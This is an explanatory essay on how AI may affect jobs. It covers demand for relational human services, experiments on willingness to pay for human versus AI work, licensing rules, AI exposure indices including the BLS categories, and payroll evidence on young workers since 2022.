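In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas explains more fully why demand for people might grow. He uses the term *relational sector* for work in which the human provider is part of what the customer buys, such as the work of nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs, tailors and live performers. As AI makes other goods cheaper, people will have money left over after buying the same things. Imas expects them to spend much of it on relational services, because these have a high *income elasticity*, which means that spending on them grows faster than income.

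A hypothetical household earns $50,000 a year and spends $40,000 on goods that AI can make and $10,000 on services from people. If AI halves the price of the goods, the household can buy everything it bought before for $30,000 and have $20,000 left. If it spends half of that on services, their share of its budget grows from 20 to 40 per cent. But if its earners lose their jobs and its income falls to $30,000, it has nothing left over. A reader of Imas's essay raised this objection, doubting that Americans would share the gains widely. Imas acknowledges that demand could collapse if wages fell far enough, but thinks this is less likely because the desire for relational services is hard to satisfy.

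History supports part of the mechanism. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, although farms produce much more food. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

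A commenter on the essay, evidently the economist Philip Trammell, whose work Imas discusses, questions whether rich people's habits today predict everyone's habits later. He says the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, yet we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then and spend almost none of our income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because people kept inventing other things to buy, and that AI should speed up such invention. Imas had already said that he isn't predicting labour's share of total income, which may fall, but only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. That is less reassuring than it sounds for someone choosing a career, because a substantial sector can still have too few openings or pay badly.

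Automation has eliminated some musicians' jobs but not others. Adam Ozimek, an economist interviewed for the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), points out that the player piano automated piano playing in the 1890s, yet bars and hotels still hire pianists. More than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most in records going back to 1850. But the American population has grown roughly fifteenfold since then, so the higher number doesn't mean that musicians are a larger share of workers. The musicians who accompanied silent films lost that work entirely, because audiences had come for the film.

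Demand for live performance is strong. Fortune (2026) reports that a record 159 million people attended Live Nation's shows in 2025 and that the company's revenue passed $25 billion. Those customers paid to see particular performers and be in the crowd, so their spending is weak evidence of what they would pay for a human bookkeeper or receptionist.

Starbucks is an example closer to ordinary work. According to Imas, the company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. Only the notes clearly depend on a person, so the example is stronger evidence that customers value hospitality in general than that they prefer human staff.

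Garicano accepts that spending will shift towards relational work, but wrote in Silicon Continent that many people will find Imas's list "a bit frightening" because it omits consultants, engineers and middle managers. He expects more of the surviving work to come from what organisations need than from what customers want, though he gives no figures comparing the two.

### What people pay for something others cannot have

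Imas bases his expectation of lasting demand partly on the desire for exclusivity. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023), Imas and Madarász tested whether people value a thing more when others want it but can't get it. Participants in all four experiments spent real money.

| Participants | Item for sale | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | Custom T-shirts | Whether they barred some people at random from buying | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
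| 274 | One custom T-shirt, sold by auction | Whether they barred some people at random from bidding | Average bid rose by $0.78 |
| 446 | Art print | How many of three other people they might bar | Offers rose by $0.68 between one and three, but only if the others might want the print more |
| 100 | Art print | Whether they barred 40 of the 100 at random | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

These results are good evidence that exclusion raises what people will pay, at least for T-shirts and prints. In the auction, barring two of six people raised bids about twice as much as adding two bidders to a group of four. But none of the four experiments compared people with machines.

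Imas and Graelin Mandel made that comparison by asking people to bid for art prints, varying how much AI involvement the description mentioned and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as reproducible, even when only one copy exists. His essay doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are.

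Machine production therefore halves the exclusivity premium. If each print sold for $100 when there were many copies, the only copy of a print would sell for $144 if a human made it and $121 if AI did. The human artist benefits from that $23 difference only if the work costs no more than $23 extra to make.

Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses and childcare workers. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he says most people may one day do work we would now call art or craft. But a patient wants a nurse's attention mainly because it helps, not because other patients go without. The print experiments don't test whether people would pay more to get that attention from a person.

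### What people say, choose and pay

Support for human work is strongest in surveys. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. But they did not have to pay, and two experiments suggest that such answers predict spending poorly.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4 in the style of Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew that AI had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing, each reader would give up to finish it. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story as less authentic and more predictable. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of time, and their average money offers differed by 0.2 cents,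 or about 1 per cent.

Over a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. Yet even in this group, those who knew AI had written the story offered about as much as those who believed Brown had. People may still refuse to start a story they know is AI-generated. This experiment couldn't detect that because everyone had already read half of the story.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 participants in which people competed with AI in a small market. Some participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They had three rounds of changes and could play the game between rounds. For the competing games, another AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and never tested the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game instead of a plain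 version.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for games that people designed with AI. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also fetched less than the AI's. Both amateurs and professionals had expected their own games to sell for more.

The researchers revealed each game's designer to some buyers. If buyers cared about human involvement, this should have reduced the AI's advantage. Across the studies, that advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last study, buyers who weren't told couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

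This is strong evidence against relying on a "made by a person" label to protect design work. It is weaker evidence about therapists or teachers, because the buyers played for about a minute and never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that knowing the producer might create a preference that a label does not.

Other research suggests people enjoy art more when they believe a person made it. But they often guess wrong about who did. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a blogger's test in late 2024, in which readers tried to identify the human works among 50 pictures. The two pictures readers most often named as favourites were both by AI, and even the readers who rated AI art lowest picked AI-made favourites. In an earlier experiment described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labelled as human-made more highly only when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-generated.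 Artists may therefore benefit from this preference only where buyers can compare human and AI art and trust the labels.

People who prefer a person at the same price may not pay much more for one. Suppose a patient would pay up to $40 more per session for a human therapist than for an equally helpful AI system. The patient would choose the therapist if the two cost the same. But if the therapist charged $150 and the AI system cost almost nothing, the patient would choose the AI system and could still truthfully tell a survey that they prefer human therapists. Human work usually costs more, so evidence of what people prefer at equal prices makes it look safer from AI than it is.

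### Companions, therapists and doctors

Many people already talk to AI about personal problems, where the preference for people ought to be strongest. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. About a third of the users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, although most still spent more time with friends. These companions compete mainly with friends, who don't charge, so their popularity is weak evidence about whether people will stop paying for human care.

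Blind comparisons are more relevant to paid work. In a Google study published in Nature in 2025, actors playing patients had text conversations with either a primary care doctor or AMIE, a medical AI system, without knowing which. Across 159 cases, the actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures, and specialist doctors who reviewed the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32. Text chat put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they couldn't examine anyone or use their voice and manner. The result is still evidence against the idea that patients will always find a doctor's conversation better.

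A 2025 study of 830 participants, published in PLOS Mental Health, found a similar result for written therapy. Participants could barely tell ChatGPT's replies to couples' problems from those of therapists, and generally rated ChatGPT's higher. The study tested single replies, whereas in a course of treatment a therapist has to keep a client coming back for months.

People found replies to their emotional experiences more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, according to nine experiments with 6,282 people published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. AI wrote all the replies. People who wanted emotional engagement also tended to choose a human over AI. So the preference for humans seems to be stronger for care than for computer games, although these experiments don't show how much extra people would pay for a human.

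Availability matters as well as price. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Klein writes that AI has often been better than the best person he could reach at the time, because his editor is sometimes asleep and he sees his therapist at most once a week. But using AI led him to consult people more. When AI flagged his symptoms as concerning, he made an appointment with his doctor, who diagnosed allergies. AI could plausibly increase demand for professionals in this way, but Klein already had a doctor and a therapist, and someone who can't afford either may use AI alone.

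Klein also worries that relational skills are becoming rarer just as they become more valuable. Young Americans spent about 12 hours a week with friends in 2003 and about five in 2024. If he is right, people who are good with others could earn more, but fewer workers would be able to move into these jobs. In the New York talk that Lichtenberg reported, Cowen said that charisma and looks will matter more. That is a harsher prediction, because training can do much less for someone's looks than for their manner with patients.

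Customers may prefer a person for only part of a job. Ozimek describes an Olive Garden where staff still greet and advise customers, but customers pay on a tablet at the table. He expects care homes to divide work in the same way, with machines lifting residents and monitoring them for falls while staff talk to them. He hopes this will give residents more time with staff. But he also says the tablets let waiters serve more tables, so a restaurant with the same number of customers could employ fewer waiters.

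### Licences, signatures and lawsuits

The law can require a person to do a job even when customers would accept a machine. A licence restricts certain work to people who have passed an examination and can lose the right to practise. A signature identifies who is responsible for a decision, such as approving a company's accounts. If the decision was negligent, the injured party can sue that person or their employer. Garicano's argument about authority inside firms relies on the same fact, that people, unlike AI agents, can suffer consequences.

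However, a company can be liable for work that no person did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible, as it would have for an employee's mistake. Because a company can be sued, buy insurance and pay damages, liability law doesn't require a human worker unless a separate rule reserves the task for a person.

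A law Illinois passed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI and requires a licensed professional to make therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling appointments. The law protects therapists in Illinois from direct replacement even if a chatbot's replies are as good as theirs. But it doesn't stop people from discussing their problems with a general chatbot, so therapists could still lose clients.

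In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and Doctronic arranged malpractice insurance for the AI system. The pilot covers renewals for existing patients, not new diagnoses. But it shows that a state can remove the need for a doctor's signature before AI becomes a legal person, and that insurance can partly replace a professional's liability.

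Professional bodies have good reason to defend such rules, since their members' incomes depend on them, and patients may support them out of caution. Pressure to relax the rules will grow if AI is cheaper and people have to wait months for an appointment. A legal requirement therefore protects a job best where mistakes are serious, the profession is well organised and customers can already get the service easily.

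Even if a rule requiring a person stays in force, it may protect few jobs. Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes on a case, and AI can prepare it so that checking and signing takes three. The law still requires a doctor for every case, but one doctor can handle as many as five did before. Cowen expects something similar at law firms. He told Sana that partners will concentrate on winning and keeping clients while firms hire fewer associates. A rule could protect more jobs by setting a minimum time for each case or a maximum number of cases per doctor, but this would keep the service expensive.

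### Why slow institutions delay change

Cowen estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the American economy will adjust slowly, more because of how organisations behave than because of legal barriers. Managers are reluctant to cut pay or dismiss people, and he expects them to be just as reluctant to tell a 40-year-old, "your whole job is different." Often a new company will have to displace the old one, which he thinks can take a generation. His nearest historical comparison is electricity, which took about 40 years to transform the economy, though he expects AI to be quicker.

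This is why he forecasts only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. If the slow half of the economy gained nothing, the other half would have to gain about a full point to produce that average. He estimated the figure by analogy with information technology in the late 1990s, so it could be too low if new companies grow faster than they did then.

Slow growth would also weaken Imas's mechanism. An extra half-point of growth a year would make the economy about 16 per cent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. That would pay for some more tutors and personal trainers, but it is far from the abundance Imas describes. Cowen adds that growth statistics leave out some of the largest benefits, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer, but a cure doesn't give a healthy household more money to spend on a tutor. If AI changes the economy slowly, it is unlikely to soon make people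 rich enough to employ everyone it displaces.

Delay greatly helps someone close to retirement. If a government office takes 15 years to adopt AI fully, a 55-year-old employee may never face the change, while a 25-year-old will face it at 40, with skills that other employers may no longer want. The delay may also end suddenly, for example if a budget crisis forces the office to cut costs or a new company wins its contracts.

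Slow institutions can also leave young people badly prepared. Cowen complained in New York that universities try to stop students from cheating with AI on tasks they won't be doing in two or three years. Professors may have secure jobs even as the first jobs their graduates would take are disappearing. An employer that never dismisses anyone can still shrink by not replacing people who leave, and then applicants find no openings.

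## How AI exposure is measured, and which occupations it reaches

If Cowen is right, AI should take less work from messy, in-person and data-poor jobs than from others. To test this, researchers need to rank occupations, and most use AI exposure scores. These scores distinguish a plumber from a programmer well but don't measure well how messy a job is.

### From a list of tasks to a score

Most AI exposure scores start with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each American occupation. Researchers rate how much AI could help with each task, then average the ratings to get a score for the occupation.

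Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, developed what became the standard method. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. If this would require extra software built around the model, they counted the task as partly exposed. They collected ratings both from people who knew language models well and from GPT-4, which rated all 19,265 tasks. Their main score is

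exposure = (D + 0.5 × P) / N

Here D is the number of directly exposed tasks, P the number of partly exposed tasks and N the total number of tasks. A job with ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed and two partly exposed, scores (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.5. If only one task were directly exposed and one partly exposed, the job would score 0.15.

Eloundou and colleagues also gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If five of the first job's ten tasks are core, its score could range from 0.37 to 0.63, depending on whether AI mainly reaches the supplemental tasks or the core ones.

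"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 per cent in occupations where they could affect at least half. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they cover the text models of early 2023, not agents that can use a web browser and office software.

The weight of 0.5 is a judgement about how much credit to give AI for software that nobody had built yet. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the 2023 ratings to count the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million if partly exposed tasks have a weight of 0, 36.2 million if the weight is 0.5 and 74.1 million if it is 1. No data can settle which weight is right, so any headline number of exposed workers should come with the weight used to calculate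 it.

Mouchel and colleagues also had seven AI models rate the tasks again for an agent that can browse the web and use office software. They gave the models recent news and research related to each task, along with survey data on the occupation, such as how often people in it talk face to face. In one version of the index, they weighted the models' ratings to fit people's observed use of Claude. In that version, 30.1 million workers, or 23 per cent, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

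Some occupations' scores changed a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, which seems too low because software can already transcribe speech. The models may have scored the job low because the instructions described an agent with no physical sensors, which could imply that it couldn't hear what people said in court.

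### What people already use AI for

A task can be feasible for AI long before anyone uses AI to do it. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure of *observed exposure*, based on how people and companies use Claude. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. A task counts fully where Claude does it automatically and half where Claude assists a person. Anthropic then averages the task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

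Computer programmers have the highest score, with 75 per cent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders, have a score of zero.

The gap between possible and actual use is large even in the most exposed field. According to Anthropic, language models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. Such gaps are hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's examples, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude doing it. Utah's pilot with Doctronic lets AI renew prescriptions, so the law may explain much of that gap. Claude's traffic also excludes the use of other companies' systems.

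Mouchel and colleagues tested the 2023 ratings against observed use by taking tasks that those ratings classed as feasible for AI and comparing the ones people use Claude for with the ones they don't. In pairs with one task of each kind, the 2023 ratings ranked the task people use Claude for higher about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The new ratings did so 64 to 67 per cent of the time. The 2023 ratings are therefore a weak guide to where people will use AI first, though they are reasonably good at identifying work it can't help with.

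Microsoft's researchers built a similar measure from conversations with its assistant, Copilot. They matched the conversations to broad work activities, such as gathering information, and accounted for how often the AI succeeded and how much of each activity it could do. The latest version also uses an AI model's classification of tasks as physical or non-physical.

Both measures depend on who uses one company's product. Surveys avoid this by asking workers about AI in general. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses survey data to track AI use by occupation and task, and describes AI use at work as "widespread but shallow." Many workers in an occupation can therefore use AI while handing over little of their work to it.

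### The US government's four categories

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began sorting occupations into categories of low, moderate, high and very high AI exposure. The method, explained in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five existing measures.

Three of the five measures estimate what AI could do. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks as described above, and Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same rules using GPT-3.5. The other two measures, from Anthropic and Microsoft, track observed use.

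BLS first converts each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median of the three ranks for what AI could do and, separately, the median of the two for observed use. If an occupation ranks at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on the first three measures and at 0.7 and 0.5 on the other two, its medians are 0.8 and 0.6. The first median would still be 0.8 if the lowest rank were 0.7 instead of 0.3, so an occupation that experts disagree about can look like a clear case. Finally, an algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians.

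TechInformed reports that 206 of the 831 occupations BLS classified, about a quarter, fall in the very high category, including web developers and customer service representatives. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, adds personal financial advisers, and lists firefighters, dental hygienists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners in the low category.

The categories depend on how occupations rank against each other, so they would not change if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. They are also partly out of date, because the three measures of what AI could do assume its abilities as of mid-2023 or earlier.

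The five measures are also not independent of each other. Eisfeldt and colleagues made their own ratings using Eloundou and colleagues' rules, and Anthropic uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks can count. A flaw in the rules could affect three of the five measures, and a mistaken rating by Eloundou and colleagues could affect two.

BLS warns that an exposure category is not a forecast of employment, pay or replacement. For example, TechInformed notes that BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5 per cent by 2035 and that of web developers to grow by nearly 4 per cent, although both are in the very high category.

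### Plumbers, carers, managers and clerks

Of Cowen's claims, the one about in-person work best matches the exposure scores. According to Nordqvist, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven exposure measures and found strong agreement among them that plumbers had minimal exposure.

The table below uses figures from *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), which compares a score for exposure to language models with a new score for exposure to robots across 22 families of occupations. Scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation, so 0 is average and 1 is well above average.

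| Occupational family | Exposure to language models | Exposure to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 1.45 | −1.11 |
| Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Business and financial | 1.19 | −1.03 |
| Management | 1.01 | −0.92 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Personal care and service | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 |
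| Transport and moving goods | −0.73 | 1.01 |
| Installation and repair | −0.84 | 0.92 |
| Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 |

The comparison covers only occupations whose official codes match in both datasets, so the computing row represents about 200,000 workers, far fewer than actually work in the field.

Of the 22 occupational families, construction, which includes plumbers, is the least exposed to language models and the most exposed to robots. A plumber's low score on most AI measures therefore depends on robots remaining limited. Personal care and healthcare support are the only two families that do not score above average on either measure, which fits Cowen's optimism about elder care. But they are close to average on robots, so the scores suggest moderate exposure.

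Low exposure scores match messy jobs much less closely. Managers have one of the messiest jobs in Garicano's scheme, yet they score higher than office clerks, whose tasks he considers easy to separate. The business and financial group, which includes accountants, also scores higher than the clerks. This doesn't contradict Garicano, who expects AI to help managers without replacing them, but it means that low exposure scores can't be used to identify messy jobs.

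Observed use suggests that managing is less exposed to AI than the managers' score implies. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity. Managers are 7 per cent of American workers and made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of Claude sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other work, and many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks. Another explanation is that much of management happens in meetings, where people are less likely to open a chatbot even if it could help.

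Even these users may not expect that limit to last, since more than a third of respondents thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Respondents are far from typical workers, as about 30 per cent work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of the American workforce.

Cowen expects many lawyers to lose income. Legal work ranks second of the 22 occupational families on exposure to language models. Sartor and colleagues compare this ranking with research by Matthias Mertens and others, who asked workers with relevant experience to judge AI output for the kind of task they do. AI could save time on 85 per cent of legal tasks, but the workers accepted only about half of the legal output without edits, the lowest rate of any family. Multiplying the two gives 42 per cent of legal tasks done acceptably, which puts legal work tenth. Across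 all the families, this combined figure ranges from 12 per cent in construction to 52 per cent in computing.

This is better evidence than a rating, because people who know the work looked at actual results. But it is already old. The researchers pooled 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the best of them did better than the average. Lawyers also do work that a written answer can't replace. Anthropic gives representing clients in court as an example of a task AI can't do.

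No score described here measures how data-poor a job is. The closest measure is a survey question about how often people in an occupation write letters and memos, one of several that Mouchel and colleagues gave their models. They found the largest increases in exposure in analytical work with many documents, which is what we would expect if written records help AI. But such work is also easy to do at a computer, and the results don't show which of the two explains the increases.

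### Pay, education and robots

Exposure to language models rises with pay and education, which fits Cowen's warning to credentialed professionals. O*NET groups occupations into five zones by how much preparation they need. Eloundou and colleagues found that no workers in the lowest zone were in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5. The share rose to 34.5 per cent in the fourth zone, then fell to 26.5 per cent in the highest, where jobs need at least four years of preparation.

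Observed use follows a similar pattern. Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 per cent more on average than the 30 per cent with no exposure, and were more likely to have a graduate degree (17.4 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent). The version of Mouchel and colleagues' index fitted to Claude use averages 0.42 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.09 for the worst-paid fifth.

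*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared 754 occupations and found that those with lower AI exposure tended to score higher for dull, dirty and dangerous conditions. The difference between offices and building sites explains part of this, but the pattern also holds within broad occupational groups. A student who chooses a career for its low exposure score may therefore end up with worse working conditions.

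Exposure to robots follows the reverse pattern, falling as pay rises and falling more steeply as required education rises. To score each occupation, Sartor and colleagues defined 16 things robots might do, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground. They had an AI model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, then weighted these ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability. The 20 most exposed occupations include pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and truck drivers, but also airline pilots, who are highly paid.

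Sartor and colleagues treat the robot score as an upper bound because it assumes that robots have the 16 capabilities and leaves out cost, reliability and safety rules. It can help a bricklayer judge how exposed the trade would be if robots had those capabilities, but it is not a forecast of whether or when they will. Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic take a more cautious approach, rating whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task.

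### How well the rankings agree

Scores designed for language models mostly rank occupations similarly. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports a correlation of 0.83 between two common measures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 between its own index and others designed for generative AI.

These figures may make the rankings look more useful than they are. Any sensible measure will rank programmers as more exposed than plumbers, and that alone produces a good deal of agreement. The Yale comparison found more disagreement near the top, among the office and professional jobs that Cowen's readers are most likely to be choosing between. The correlation between Mouchel and colleagues' ranking and the 2023 one is 0.92 when partly exposed tasks get half weight, but only 0.54 when only directly exposed tasks count.

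Rankings have also shifted considerably with the technology. The index in *Nine Raters, One Index* correlates at −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's older estimates of which jobs computers would take, and at −0.47 with a patent-based index of exposure to robots. Someone who used Frey and Osborne's estimates to choose a safe career would often now be in an occupation ranked as highly exposed. Today's rankings, most of which leave out robots, could turn out to be just as misleading.

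*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) bases its ratings on Moravec's paradox to try to avoid depending on the abilities of any particular model. It divides the paradox into several hypotheses and uses an AI model to rate occupations on each one separately. The ratings were highly correlated, which the paper takes as a sign that the method is reliable. But they could also be correlated because the model's answers all reflect one general impression of each occupation.

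### What an average of tasks leaves out

Messiness depends on how tasks affect one another, which an average of separate task ratings doesn't measure. In the earlier example, AI could take over four of the insurance adviser's eight hours, so a score weighted by time would be 0.5. The score would be the same whether each handoff took four minutes or ten, but the company gains from splitting the job if handoffs take four minutes and loses if they take ten.

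BLS says that all five of its sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks and the ways those parts complement each other. Eloundou and colleagues, who built exposure scores themselves, warned in 2023 that task lists may leave out necessary but unstated skills, and that some tasks depend on others. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists describe most jobs poorly.

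An average exposure score also doesn't show how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. A job with five directly exposed tasks and five unexposed ones scores 0.5, and so does a job with ten partly exposed tasks. Anthropic cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment may change only once AI has reached every task. It also cites research by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who argue that employers need fewer workers as average exposure rises, but that this effect is weaker when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. On both accounts the first job is safer, because AI doesn't touch five of its tasks. Researchers could calculate this spread from existing ratings, but they still wouldn't know how much it costs to separate the tasks.

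Most scores also don't distinguish whether AI helps workers or replaces them, a question that Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open. Anthropic partly corrects for this by giving assistance half weight, but its measure reflects how people use Claude now. An AI assistant that drafts replies for a customer service agent today may send them without her next year.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) tries to measure directly how much AI can help people do their jobs, using an index of 207 occupations. The index correlates at 0.85 with a broad version of Eloundou and colleagues' score, but at only 0.21 with the version that counts only directly exposed tasks. The paper also analysed 11 indices together. One dimension, the general relevance of AI to thinking work, accounted for 62 per cent of the differences between occupations. A second, which separated measures of help from measures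 of replacement, brought the total to 77 per cent.

This suggests that researchers can partly separate the two, but that existing scores mostly reflect whether a job involves any thinking work. The paper also treats direct exposure as a measure of replacement, which is questionable because a task counts as directly exposed when a model alone can halve the time it takes, and a worker may still do the other half.

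In-person content is easier to include. When Mouchel and colleagues added their background information, the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, before any fitting to Claude's usage. This large drop can't be credited to the data on face-to-face contact alone, because the package also included news and research. It also required the models to split each task into steps and rate it by whichever step takes most of the time, so an hour of report writing after a day of inspections can't make the whole task count as exposed.

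This method accounts for links between the steps of a task, but not between the tasks in a job. It can lower the score for reading a scan if most of the time goes to a step AI can't speed up. But the score wouldn't change even if Garicano is right that radiologists read a scan better after talking to the patient.

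## Employment since 2022, and whether AI or remote work explains it

Economists can match AI exposure scores to payroll records to check whether the most exposed occupations have lost jobs. In the United States, these occupations employ fewer people in their early twenties than they did in late 2022, but not fewer older people. Some economists suspect AI, while others blame remote work, which spread through many of the same occupations. Cowen's advice against working from home relies on research that attributes the decline to remote work.

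### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' scores for exposure to AI, then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

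Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent. That fits Cowen's remark in July that AI did not seem to be destroying the job market for the young, but growth elsewhere does little to help someone who trained for an exposed occupation.

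Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Firms reduced their young workforce by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their employer after 2022. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

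The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating when Claude does the whole task, such as formatting a document, and as assisting when it explains something, checks someone's work or helps improve a draft. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how common each kind of use is. Where automating uses were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for 26- to 30-year-olds and close to zero for people over 40. Assisting uses had no such link with falling employment, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where those uses were more common.

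A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. But the tasks people hand over to Claude entirely may be routine ones that firms would have cut or sent abroad anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

### In-person, messy and data-poor jobs in the payroll data

Of Cowen's three kinds of safer work, in-person work has the best record. Movers, cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed group. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose in about 60 per cent of that group's occupations, compared with about 30 per cent of those in the most exposed group. An earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), with data to September 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak, while employment of nursing, psychiatric and home health aides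 was growing faster among young workers than among older ones.

Beginners in messy jobs did less well. Marketing and sales managers do the kind of varied, negotiated work that Garicano considers safe, yet employment of the youngest ones fell, though less sharply than for software developers. Employment of young production supervisors rose, but by less than for supervisors over 35. A 24-year-old with "manager" in their title may have a much narrower job than a 45-year-old with the same title, so these figures are weak evidence against Garicano's theory. But they do suggest that choosing an occupation known for messy work won't protect someone who starts at the bottom of it.

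The August version also includes a rough test of whether tacit, or unrecorded, knowledge protects jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an AI model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate how much each job relies on tacit knowledge and on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

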